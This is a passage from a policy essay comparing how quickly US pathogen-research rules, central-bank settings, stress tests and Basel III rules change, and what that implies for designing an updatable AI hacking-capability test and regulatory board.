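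The pause took effect much faster. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) came out two days after the order. A second notice on 18 June gave grantees until the end of that month to identify affected work, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

The new policy was due on 2 September 2025. Later that month, Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky virus research. The White House approved the policy on 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order and 321 days late, and published it eight days later.

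### What was in force in late 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2024 policy and the earlier ones from 2012, 2014 and 2017. It bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research. They may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research only after a single national review body has confirmed that the project is not in the banned category.

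A scientist must first state in writing whether a proposal falls into either group. If it might, the scientist and a committee at their institution weigh the risks and benefits and prepare a plan to keep the work within the rules. The national body then has 90 days, "to the extent practicable", to advise the funding agency. In an emergency it can aim for 30 days. The body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work raises no concern.

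Little of this seems to have been running by late November. The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the national body and 120 days, until 17 November, to publish guidance for institutions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) repeated both deadlines and said that flagged projects would stay paused until NIH had set its own requirements. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes to research rules, still listed the policy under future changes and showed no NIH guidance for it. The newest entry was dated 16 November, so the list could have missed a notice issued around the deadline. By then, NIH had published its guidance for a related policy on screening synthetic DNA orders.

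Whether NIH was late also depends on which of the policy's two deadlines applies. The section on implementation sets a limit of 120 days for the guidance, but the introduction allows agencies 180 days, until 16 January 2027. This inconsistency is a careless mistake in a policy that carries penalties for missing its requirements.

The old review system therefore ended before the new one could take cases. Nineteen months after the order, the pause still applied to the projects that NIH had flagged. The guidelines on recombinant DNA and separate regulations for laboratories that hold certain listed pathogens and toxins remained in effect.

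### The scientists' case against vague rules

*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu, says 40 projects were suspended in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH also stopped some antibody research that had no direct connection with making a pathogen more dangerous. If the report is right, the pause stopped a good deal of work that few people would have called a pandemic risk.

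Part of the reason was the definition in the notice of June 2025, which covered research on an agent "with the potential to cause disease by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility" (quoted in University of Maine's *Biosafety*, 2025). It set no minimum for how dangerous the result had to be. Institutions that could lose their funding for a wrong answer therefore had a strong incentive to report too much.

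To meet the 2026 policy's definition, the work must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", which could include a surge of patients large enough to impair a health system. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes a change from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the work's possible consequences. The new definition can cover new dangers without an amendment but, like other rules without details, gives less guidance on any given project.

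The policy forbids work that poses a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome but permits work that has only the potential for one. It defines potential as a likelihood that experts would consider non-trivial, but it doesn't define substantial risk. A footnote says reviewers should weigh the benefit of work on medical treatments against the possible harm, but doesn't explain how. A scientist who fails to recognise and report banned work can lose current federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

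Huxiu quotes two experts who worry about the policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control of such research, thinks it could be too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist, regards it as an attempt to discourage infectious disease research in general. Other specialists fear that the limits will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

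Lipsitch's criticism is harder for the government to dismiss because he shares the policy's aim. It also repeats what GAO found in 2023. Three administrations have now changed what the definition covers, but none has given reviewers a way to apply it consistently. Publishing decisions on real cases might help more than redrafting the definition again. The national body must report on its recommendations every year, which would help if the reports give reasons, but it can't start reporting on cases while they are on hold.

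### Who reviews whom

The first reviewers of recombinant DNA research were mostly people who did it or hoped to. They knew the subject, and some argued for strict rules even though this went against their own interest. But they also chose which questions to consider. The organisers of Asilomar limited the discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out weapons and the ethics of altering genes. The public members who joined later could raise these issues, but scientists still outnumbered them two to one.

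The new policy is less demanding about who sits on review committees than the 1978 rules were. It requires each institution's committee to have at least five members with relevant scientific knowledge and no conflict of interest in the project, but only encourages institutions to include people from the local community. A university could fill the committee with its own staff, who all have some interest in the university winning grants.

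NIH has its own conflict of interest because it funds much of the research it oversees. If it admits that a project is too dangerous, it also admits that it should not have funded it. In 2017, GAO raised a similar problem with the programme that inspects laboratories holding listed pathogens, because the two departments that run it also own some of those laboratories. The national review body should reduce NIH's conflict, as it will serve all the funding agencies and must publish its members' names, which the health department never did for the 2017 group. But it is less independent than its official name, "Independent third-party review body", suggests. The agencies set it up, officials sit on it alongside outside experts, and the agency that wants to fund a project receives the advice and makes the decision.

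Its independence from politicians looks weaker still. The White House wrote the policy and has the final say over every agency's plan to implement it. Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* reports that the administration also ended more than 100 independent advisory panels after a February 2025 order. *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook* (Abrams, 2026) reports that 75 of the health department's 273 committees were ended in 2025. Abrams works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that strongly opposes the cuts, but the count comes from a government database and public notices. Public Citizen lists the committee that succeeded the RAC in 2019 among those the department ended or overhauled.

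None of these policies fully covers privately funded work. An institution that takes federal money for the life sciences must check all its research in the field, whoever pays for it, and report once a year any risky projects that have other funding. A company that takes no federal money is strongly encouraged to do the same but not required to, and is warned that it may otherwise find it harder to win federal funds or contracts later. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping such work everywhere would need a new law, and the options are left to a working group. The regulations on listed pathogens do bind private laboratories, because Congress passed laws for that purpose, but they apply only to what is on the list.

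In early 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, filled this gap locally by making NIH's guidelines binding on all recombinant DNA research within its limits, including any by companies. A panel of residents without expertise in the field had recommended this after several months of hearings.

### How long each step has taken

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Berg's letter, 26 July 1974 | First NIH guidelines, 23 June 1976 | 698 |
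| First NIH guidelines, 23 June 1976 | First major revision in force, 2 January 1979 | 923 |
| Funding pause, 17 October 2014 | Review framework, 19 December 2017 | 1,159 |
| NSABB's proposals, 27 January 2023 | Planned start of the 2024 policy, 6 May 2025 | 830 |
| Order to replace that policy, 5 May 2025 | New policy approved, 20 July 2026 | 441 |

Each pause began within days of being decided on. A provisional rule took seven months in 1975 if the Asilomar statement counts as one, and close to two years if only the full guidelines do. The last row looks fast beside the others, but it covers only the time to approve a text, not the time to get a system working. Officials have been trying since at least 2012 to decide which pathogen research needs special review, and they had still not finished in late 2026.

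Part of the difference between the 1970s and the later cases may be whom the delay harmed. The scientists who called the first pause wanted to return to their experiments, and many of them helped write the rules that would let them. In 2025 the pause held up the laboratories' work, while White House officials wrote the policy. Missing a deadline did the officials very little harm, and anyone who wanted the research to stop for good had reason to be content with the delay. The EU's delayed AI standards had the opposite effect, since companies could keep selling while they waited.

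If a body responsible for the hacking test had the power to hold back a new model that showed an unexpected ability, it could act within days, without waiting for consensus on a permanent rule, and then allow release under provisional conditions. The law creating the power should also specify what happens if the body misses its own deadline. Developers would gain by stalling if the pause lapsed automatically, but the body would have no reason to hurry if the pause continued automatically. Requiring the body to renew the pause publicly every month or two, with reasons, would put some pressure on both the developers and the body.

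### Where the comparison with AI fails

NIH could stop 40 projects with a notice because it was funding them. Frontier developers are funded by investors and customers, so no public funder can suspend their work by changing the terms of a grant. A government would need to pass a law or act through someone the developers depend on. The policy on synthetic DNA partly works through suppliers in this way. By 13 July 2027, according to Harvard's list, researchers with federal funding must buy their DNA from suppliers that screen orders, which gives private suppliers a reason to screen. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy won't cover other buyers unless Congress acts.

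A voluntary pause would also be harder to arrange in AI. The biologists of 1974 had no products on sale, and a laboratory that waited a few months risked little more than coming second to a discovery. A frontier AI developer that waited could lose customers to a rival within weeks. The biologists also paused when their field was new. By the time of the bird flu dispute, researchers had built careers and large programmes on the work, and they paused only after the most controversial experiments were complete.

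Speed also matters more in AI. The national body has 90 days for a review, which is longer than the two and a half months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The White House must review the whole policy at least every four years. At their recent pace, METR's time horizons would double thirteen times in four years.

A pause gives rule-makers more time only if it stops the right activity. When biologists postpone an experiment, they also postpone the danger they feared. If a government blocked the release of a new AI model, the developer could still train its successor and use both inside the company. Over the 441 days that the White House needed for its new policy, time horizons would grow about sixteenfold, and the resulting rule would rest on evidence from much weaker models. To stop that growth, every leading developer, in more than one country, would have to pause training new models.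 The pathogen policy contains nothing comparable. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biology, and purely computational research falls outside its prohibition unless a foreign country or institution of concern takes part. For that work, the White House has promised only that a group of officials will watch developments.

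## A fixed mandate with adjustable settings: central banks

Three administrations have changed the American definition of dangerous pathogen research, and each had to issue a new policy to do it. A central bank, which manages a country's money and often supervises its banks, can change most of its decisions without new legislation. In 1977, Congress told the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to pursue maximum employment and stable prices. The Federal Reserve has since changed its main interest rate well over a hundred times under the same instruction.

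A central bank can change an interest rate overnight and a bank's required safety margin within months, but changing the rules for calculating that margin can take a decade.

### Interest rates

The Federal Open Market Committee sets the Federal Reserve's main interest rate at eight scheduled meetings a year. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, it cut the rate twice before its next scheduled meeting, by half a percentage point on 3 March and by a full point on Sunday 15 March. The second cut took effect the next day. Nine of the ten voting members supported it, and the tenth wanted a smaller cut. Because the decision needed only a majority, the committee could act without answering the objection first.

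The committee also did not need the banks to cooperate. The Federal Reserve pays interest on the money banks keep with it, so a bank has little reason to lend to anyone else at a much lower rate. When the Federal Reserve changes the rate it pays, market rates follow, and nobody has to inspect the banks for compliance.

### Capital buffers and stress tests

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators require banks to hold capital equal to at least a set percentage of their risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. National authorities can add a countercyclical capital buffer, normally between zero and 2.5% of those assets, which they raise when lending booms and release when it falls sharply.

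On 11 March 2020 the Bank of England cut the British buffer from 1% to zero with immediate effect. When it announced a return to 1%, on 13 December 2021, it gave banks a year to comply. The international rules provide for this difference because a bank can stop holding extra capital at once but needs time to raise it. The Federal Reserve has had its own version since 2016 but had not raised it above zero by 2025, and an adjustable setting is not much faster than a fixed rule if the authority is unwilling to change it.

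The yearly stress test estimates how banks would cope with a severe recession. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who worked at the Treasury during the financial crisis, recounts its origins in his speech *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). In 2009 officials tested 19 large institutions against a deeper recession than forecasters expected. Ten needed more capital, $75 billion in all, and nine of those raised their share from private investors within six months.

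The Federal Reserve now writes a new scenario every year and runs the banks' data through its own models to estimate how far each bank's capital would fall. Since 2020, that fall plus a year of planned dividends has determined the bank's stress capital buffer. If a bank's capital would fall from 12% of its risk-weighted assets to 9%, and its planned dividends equal 0.5%, its buffer is 3.5%. Adding this to the fixed minimum of 4.5% means the bank must hold capital of at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, before any other surcharges.

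A standing framework limits how much the scenario can change. For example, unemployment normally has to peak at 10% or more, which makes it harder for officials to design a mild recession scenario in a year when banks are complaining. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment peaks at exactly 10% and house prices fall by about 30%, according to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

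Even this setting changes slowly by the standards of AI. The 2025 test started from the banks' accounts of 31 December 2024, and the Federal Reserve (2025) announced the resulting requirements on 29 August, to take effect on 1 October. The update lag was nine months, 50% longer than for the hacking test in the first section.

### The Basel rules

The rules on what counts as capital and how to weigh risks come mainly from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. It decides by consensus. Under its charter, its decisions have no legal force, so each member has to put them into national law. The committee grades how faithfully its members have done so and publishes the results, but it can't penalise members for a bad grade. In 2014 it graded the EU's version "materially non-compliant".

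The committee published its first proposals for Basel III, its response to the financial crisis, in December 2009 and agreed on the main text a year later. American and European rules based on it began to apply in January 2014. Four years is quick for an agreement of this kind, and the recent crisis probably sped it up.

The last part, which American bankers call the "endgame", has gone much more slowly. It limits how far banks can reduce their requirements by using their own risk models. Members argued over the limit for about a year before agreeing in December 2017 that requirements could not fall below 72.5% of what the standard formula would produce. They planned to start in January 2022 but later delayed the start by a year because of the pandemic. The EU began to apply most of the package in January 2025.

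The American agencies proposed their version in July 2023. Nearly 32 months later, on 19 March 2026, they made what Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) calls a second full attempt. The new proposals formally rescind the earlier ones (Holland & Knight, 2026). Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the month. A vote then would come nine years after the international agreement.

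| Decision | Start | In force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US interest rate cut | Vote, 15 March 2020 | 16 March 2020 | 1 day |
| UK countercyclical buffer, cut | Announcement, 11 March 2020 | 11 March 2020 | Same day |
| UK countercyclical buffer, raised | Announcement, 13 December 2021 | 13 December 2022 | 1 year |
| US stress capital buffers, 2025 | Bank data, 31 December 2024 | 1 October 2025 | 9 months |
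| Basel III, main part | First proposal, December 2009 | January 2014 (US and EU) | 4 years |
| Basel III, endgame | Agreement, December 2017 | Not final in the US by early December 2026 | 9 years so far |

At their recent pace, the time horizons METR measures for AI models would double about thirty times in nine years. But throughout the dispute over the Basel III endgame, authorities could release capital buffers, write new stress-test scenarios and change interest rates under the existing rules.

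### Why politicians give up control

The main argument for letting an independent institution set interest rates comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. The best policy to announce in advance can stop being the best one to carry out once people have acted on the announcement, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

A small example, in the form that Robert Barro and David Gordon gave the argument in 1983, shows the problem. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches what people expected, and falls by one point for each point of unexpected inflation, because wages lag behind prices. If π is inflation and πᵉ is expected inflation, unemployment is

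u = 5 − (π − πᵉ)

Suppose the government would like 3% unemployment and no inflation, and measures its failure as

loss = (u − 3)² + π²

If the government promises zero inflation, and people believe it and sign wage contracts accordingly, the government can do better by breaking the promise. Inflation of 1% would cut unemployment from 5% to 4% and the loss from 4 to 2. But people learn to expect the broken promise, and 2% is the only expected rate that the government has no reason to depart from. Inflation is then 2%, unemployment is back at 5%, and the loss is 8, twice what it would have been if the government had kept its promise.

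| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government keeps its promise | 0% | 0% | 5% | 4 |
| Government breaks it by surprise | 0% | 1% | 4% | 2 |
| People expect the government to inflate | 2% | 2% | 5% | 8 |
| Conservative central banker decides | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 4.25 |

The last row shows Kenneth Rogoff's remedy, from *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985). The government appoints a "conservative" central banker, who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and lets that person decide. A banker who gives inflation four times as much weight chooses inflation of only 0.5%, and people know it. The outcome is nearly as good as a promise the government could keep. Rogoff added that the banker should not care only about inflation, because such a person would do too little about unemployment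 after a shock such as a jump in oil prices.

A government could face the same temptation with the hacking test. It might announce that it will hold back any model that fails. But once a developer had built such a model, with customers waiting and a foreign competitor close behind, the government might prefer to let it through. A developer that expected this would spend less on passing the test. Developers would be more likely to believe the threat if it came from an independent board that cared more than the government about preventing attacks.

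The argument concerns only independence from politicians. It offers no safeguard against banks persuading the conservative central banker to go easy on them, and a central banker can be tough on inflation but lenient about capital requirements.

### Whether independence lowers inflation

Economists test the argument by scoring central banks' laws. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti rated 72 countries on 16 criteria, such as how long the governor serves, who can dismiss the governor and whether the bank must lend to the government. In rich countries, more legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries it did not. How often the governor was replaced was a better guide to inflation there, because a president can replace governors frequently even when the law promises them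 a long term.

Davide Romelli's *Trends in Central Bank Independence* (2024) extends a newer and more detailed index to cover 155 countries from 1923 to 2023. It records 370 reforms and a trend towards more independence that continued despite political attacks on central banks after the financial crisis. Like Cukierman's index, it measures independence as written in law.

It is less clear whether independence causes low inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that both result from a financial industry that dislikes inflation and is strong enough to get its way. In *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?*, Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) found that independence explained little after they accounted for other differences, such as openness to trade. Countries also tend to reform their central banks when they have already decided to fight inflation, so a fall in inflation after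 a reform is weak evidence on its own that the reform caused it. Independence probably helps where politicians and courts respect it, but the correlation doesn't show that another country could lower inflation by copying the law that grants it.

If Posen is right that central banks keep their independence from politicians partly because banks and investors support it, an AI board modeled on them might need a similarly powerful ally. Frontier developers are the obvious candidates, but they would probably support the board only while its decisions suited them.

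### The Federal Reserve after Trump v. Slaughter

American law protects the Federal Reserve's governors by giving them 14-year terms and allowing the president to remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 President Trump tried to remove Governor Lisa Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. Lower courts kept her in office while she sued.

The Supreme Court decided her case and a related one on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the Federal Trade Commission, it overruled a 1935 precedent and held that the president may dismiss the commission's members at will. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) reads the decision as a general rule covering the principal officers of executive agencies throughout the government.

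In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to make an exception for the Federal Reserve. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority based the exception on a tradition dating to the first Congress, which created a national bank whose directors did not answer to the president. The Court also held that a governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. Cook had received neither. According to Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed's Cook*, Chief Justice Roberts warned that without such limits any alleged misstep could become "a ready pretext for a governor's removal".

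The protection has gaps. The Court required a "substantial threshold" for cause but did not define it, and left the lower courts to decide whether the facts allow the president to remove Cook. It also wrote that Congress may not give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Justice Barrett, dissenting, asked whether all of the Fed's existing regulatory powers are close enough to monetary policy to qualify. The protection is therefore more secure for interest-rate decisions than for stress tests, which are more similar to AI safety tests.

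Congress could pass a law protecting the presidential appointees who lead an American AI board from removal, but *Slaughter* suggests that the courts would strike it down unless the board's defenders found a precedent from the founding era. The Court's remark about attenuated powers would be an obstacle to adding the hacking test to the Federal Reserve's duties. Congress could still require the AI board to publish its votes and reasons, so that political pressure would at least be visible. A private body, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers, raises different questions. Other countries are free to copy the central bank model more closely.

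### How much influence the banks have

Basel II, the committee's 2004 agreement, is the usual example of capture. Ranjit Lall's *From Failure to Failure* (2012) argues that large international banks reached the committee first, through a lobby group, the Institute of International Finance, while the basic approach was still undecided. They won the right to calculate their credit risk with their own internal models. Smaller banks and banks from developing countries arrived after the important choices had been made. When American regulators tested the new rules on banks' figures, required capital fell by 15.5% overall and by 26% at the median bank.

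Kevin Young disagreed in *Transnational Regulatory Capture?*, published in the same journal that year. Young found that the banks' groups had remarkable access to the committee, but that it often refused their requests. American regulators also reacted to the trial figures by delaying the new rules and limiting how far required capital could fall.

Both accounts could be right. A lobby that gets the basic method it wants can be refused most of its later requests and still gain far more than it loses. Counting refused requests would then overstate the committee's independence. But the banks' success in getting internal models accepted doesn't prove capture, since many supervisors sincerely believed the models measured risk better than a crude formula.

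Evidence from the United States suggests that organisations influence regulators in more than one way. Pamela Ban and Hye Young You (2019), in *Presence and Influence in Lobbying*, identified more than 2,900 organisations that lobbied over the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the crisis. The securities regulator was more likely to cite organisations in its final rules if they had met its officials or hired its former staff. However, an agency may cite a comment to reject it, and well-connected organisations may simply write better comments.

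Federal and state supervisors take turns examining some American banks on a fixed schedule, so differences between banks can't explain differences in the supervisors' ratings. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded these banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and the study found no support for the idea that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. For AI, this suggests that a test's result may depend on who runs it, even when the standard's wording is identical, and that banning staff from moving to the companies they oversee would not fully solve the problem.

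The Basel III endgame shows how hard it can be to separate pressure from banks and pressure from politicians. The agencies estimated that their 2023 proposal would raise large banks' capital requirements by about 16%. It met what Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies Basel III Endgame* (2026) calls "significant backlash", including a public campaign by the banks. According to the OCC (2026), one of the three agencies, the 2026 version would modestly reduce large banks' capital requirements but leave capital well above its pre-crisis level. The banks got much of what they wanted, but between the two proposals a new president had also taken office and promoted Bowman, who had voted against the first.

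### Whether to publish the test

Banks can prepare for a stress test more easily if they know the models behind it. Suppose the Federal Reserve's model predicts losses of 5% on a certain kind of loan, but a bank knows from experience that 8% is more likely. If the bank can see the model, it can buy more of those loans to look safer in the test, even though they make it riskier.

Something similar happened even under partial secrecy. In the late 2010s, Barr recounts, some banks bought cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts reduced the banks' projected losses by billions of dollars but offered little actual protection, because they would have become too expensive to renew in a real recession. Supervisors eventually stopped the practice.

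Secrecy also has drawbacks. A bank whose requirement rises by a percentage point may have to cut its dividends, but it can't check the model behind the increase if that model is secret. GAO (2024) interviewed representatives of 12 banks, who mostly approved of recent changes to the tests, though some wanted more information. Christopher Waller, another governor, supported disclosure, saying it would improve accountability and confidence that the process is fair (Waller (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*). If the models were public, outside economists could also find mistakes that help the banks as well as those that hurt them.

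The Federal Reserve had long looked for a compromise, and from 2019 it published more about its stress-test models, but not everything. It gave way on 23 December 2024, when it issued a statement promising major changes, *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework* (Federal Reserve, 2024). Bank trade associations sued that month. Bowman said on 24 October 2025, when the board announced its detailed proposals, that it had made the promise "in an effort to avoid litigation" (Federal Reserve, 2025). No court had ruled that the old test was unlawful.

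Barr cast the only vote against the proposals. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he argued that banks would object to every assumption that raised their requirements and keep quiet about those that were too generous, so each round of comments would loosen the test. He also argued that a yearly public review would make the models slow to change, and he cited a precedent. Before 2008, a regulator ran a stress test on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant American mortgage companies, but the test became formulaic and missed their growing risks. Scott Frame and colleagues (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the regulator never updated the model's parameters while the rule was in force.

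Barr also pointed out that changing the models can change the requirement. The new models for credit, market and operational losses would have raised the banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in 2024 or 2025, or roughly $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected no material change overall, because a revised model of the banks' revenue would offset most of the increase. Barr doubted the offset would last, since the revenue model relies partly on the banks' own estimates.

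*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by six votes to one. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes them as close to the 2025 proposals. The Federal Reserve will invite comments every year on the scenario and on major changes to the models. From 2028 it will average each bank's last two results, and it expects requirements to vary about half as much from year to year. It also opened another consultation on how to model part of the banks' revenue, so the piece that Barr distrusted was still unsettled.

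The reform has already delayed updates to the setting. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze the banks' stress capital buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on the models. It still ran the test that June, but the results did not change any bank's requirement. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' capital fell by less in the test than in any year since 2020. The freeze may have kept some requirements higher than a new calculation would have, so it did not simply favour the banks, but it left the requirements based on accounts from the end of 2024.

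The future tests will also use older accounts. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025) reports that the proposal moved the starting date for the banks' accounts from 31 December back to 30 September, to leave time for comments. If requirements still take effect in October or later, the newest accounts will be at least a year old by then. Averaging the results of two tests raises the average age of the accounts to at least eighteen months.

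Barr would prefer to separate the stress test from capital requirements altogether. Supervisors could then vary the scenarios freely and keep the details confidential, because the result would not automatically trigger a legal requirement. But a bank could find it easier to ignore a bad result, so supervisors would have to follow up on each one and argue for a remedy.

The choice between disclosure and secrecy would be starker for the hacking test. A bank has to rearrange its business to exploit a disclosed model, but a developer can train its AI model directly on disclosed tasks, which makes a pass very weak evidence that the model is safe. But if the test were secret, a mistake in the scoring software might fail a safe model, and the developer could not find it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method, the scoring rules and old tasks but keep the current tasks secret. A developer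 that failed could ask an outside reviewer, bound to confidentiality, to examine the tasks and the model's answers. The law should explicitly allow this arrangement, given how quickly the Federal Reserve retreated when it expected a lawsuit.

### Fast and slow layers for AI

The central bank model suggests dividing the hacking test according to how quickly each part goes out of date.

| Who decides | Central bank example | Hacking test | How often it changes |
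|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Stable prices and maximum employment | Developers may not release a model that gives unskilled users substantial help in breaking into computer networks | Every decade or so |
| Board | Interest rate, countercyclical buffer | Highest score a model may reach with its safeguards on | Every three months, or within days in an emergency |
| Staff | Stress-test models | Tasks, scaffold and computing budget | Whenever a better method appears |

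If the board met every three months and used month-old evidence, the evidence behind its current settings would be two and a half months old on average. At the recent pace, time horizons grow by a factor of about 1.6 in that time, compared with a factor of about ten over the longer lag of the yearly body in the first section. The law could stay the same for years because it would not mention any score or task.

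AI rules would need to reverse the timing used in banking. A central bank can relax the countercyclical buffer at once but has to give notice before tightening it, because banks need relief quickly in a crisis. An AI emergency would more likely involve a model with an unexpected ability, so the board should be able to tighten the threshold at once but have to give notice before relaxing it. Developers would dislike the uncertainty, but the law could limit it by making any emergency change lapse unless the board confirms it at its next regular meeting.

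The staff's freedom also needs a limit, for the reason Barr gave about the $115 billion. Suppose the board allows a score of up to 40%, and a model scores 35%. If the staff then improve the scaffold and the same model scores 50%, it now fails without a vote by the board. To prevent this, the staff could run the old and new tests on the same models and report the difference, and the board could then decide whether to move the threshold. The comparison would take perhaps a few weeks, a reasonable delay to keep the decision with the people who answer for it.

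This division would also partly protect against capture, because developers could comment on a scaffold without gaining a say over the pass mark. But Lall's account of Basel II suggests that whoever chooses the basic method gains the most, so the staff who design the first test would need independence at least as much as the board.

### What an AI board would lack

Statisticians publish an inflation figure every month that most people accept, which gives central banks an advantage that a law can't create. The British government sets a target of 2%, and if inflation misses it by more than a percentage point, the governor of the Bank of England must explain why in an open letter. The public can see when the bank has been too lenient or too strict.

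Nobody has a comparable number for the danger of AI models, since METR's time horizons measure only ability. If a year passes without a serious attack, the board's threshold may have been right, or far too strict, or the country may have been lucky. Critics could therefore accuse the board of capture or excessive caution whatever it did, and the evidence would rarely settle the argument. Bank supervisors have the same difficulty because crises are rare. This may be one reason their stress tests cause more disputes over method than the inflation target does.

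An AI board would also lack a tool it could use without developers' cooperation. The Federal Reserve tightens policy by raising the interest rate it pays on banks' deposits, but a board that wanted to tighten the hacking test would have to get each model from its developer, test it and order the developer to withhold it if it failed. The developer could hand the model over late, submit a version with stronger safeguards than the one it plans to sell, or go to court. A law against releasing a model without the board's certificate could reduce these problems, because any delay would then postpone the release. The law would not give the board power over a model that the developer used only inside the company.

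## What sets off a revision and who supplies the evidence

Central banks review interest rates on a fixed schedule, but few AI rules have one. A standards body that could rewrite the hacking test in a week would still leave it unchanged if nobody had to review it, or if only the developers knew it had stopped working.

A revision can start because a set date arrives, the old rule expires, a measurement crosses a set level, something goes wrong, or outsiders ask for it.

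### Review dates

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies heavily on dates. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

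By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The Legislature then decides whether to change them.

The department therefore has to write a report by that date, but nobody has to act on it. Even if the Legislature wanted to act, a recommendation made on 1 January 2027 would usually change the law a year later, because new Californian laws normally take effect on the 1 January after they pass unless two-thirds of each house vote to treat them as urgent. With an update lag of at least twelve months and a revision interval of twelve months, the evidence behind the definitions would be at least eighteen months old on average, long enough for METR's time horizons to double five times.

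Review dates also slip when the people responsible face no consequences for missing them, as happened with the EU's AI standards and the American pathogen policy. Sometimes the regulated company sets the date. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they specify.

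### Expiry dates

An expiry date gives a rule's supporters a strong reason to finish the next version on time, but it also lets opponents end the rule by doing nothing. An American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, although it had supporters in both parties. Congress was deadlocked over the budget and did not revive the law until 12 November, so companies spent six weeks unsure whether it still protected them.

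The body could avoid such a gap by deciding in advance what applies if it misses the date. For example, the task list in the hacking test could expire after six months. If no new list was ready by then, an outside tester would have to examine each model with the best available methods before its release. Developers would find this less predictable than a fixed list, so they would have some reason to help finish the new one.

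### Measurements

A body can also commit to a review whenever a measurement reaches a set level. Reviews then come sooner when progress speeds up, and nobody has to forecast its pace. Britain's AI minister told Parliament on 7 September that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were well above that trend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). A body that had promised to review its hacking test after every doubling would have done so about every five months at first, and more often once those models appeared.

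Whoever takes the measurement effectively decides when the review starts. Developers have this power under their own safety policies, which twelve companies had published by December 2025. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025), every policy in METR's original 2024 review used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or to automate AI research. A company promises to strengthen its safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, but it also runs the tests and interprets the results. If it puts little effort into testing, its models will seem to reach the threshold later than they do.

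The measurement can also stop distinguishing the best models, as METR's January 2026 tasks did within four months. A body should therefore set its trigger well below the top of the scale, for instance by starting work on harder tasks when the best model solves 70% of the current ones.

### Why compute thresholds go out of date

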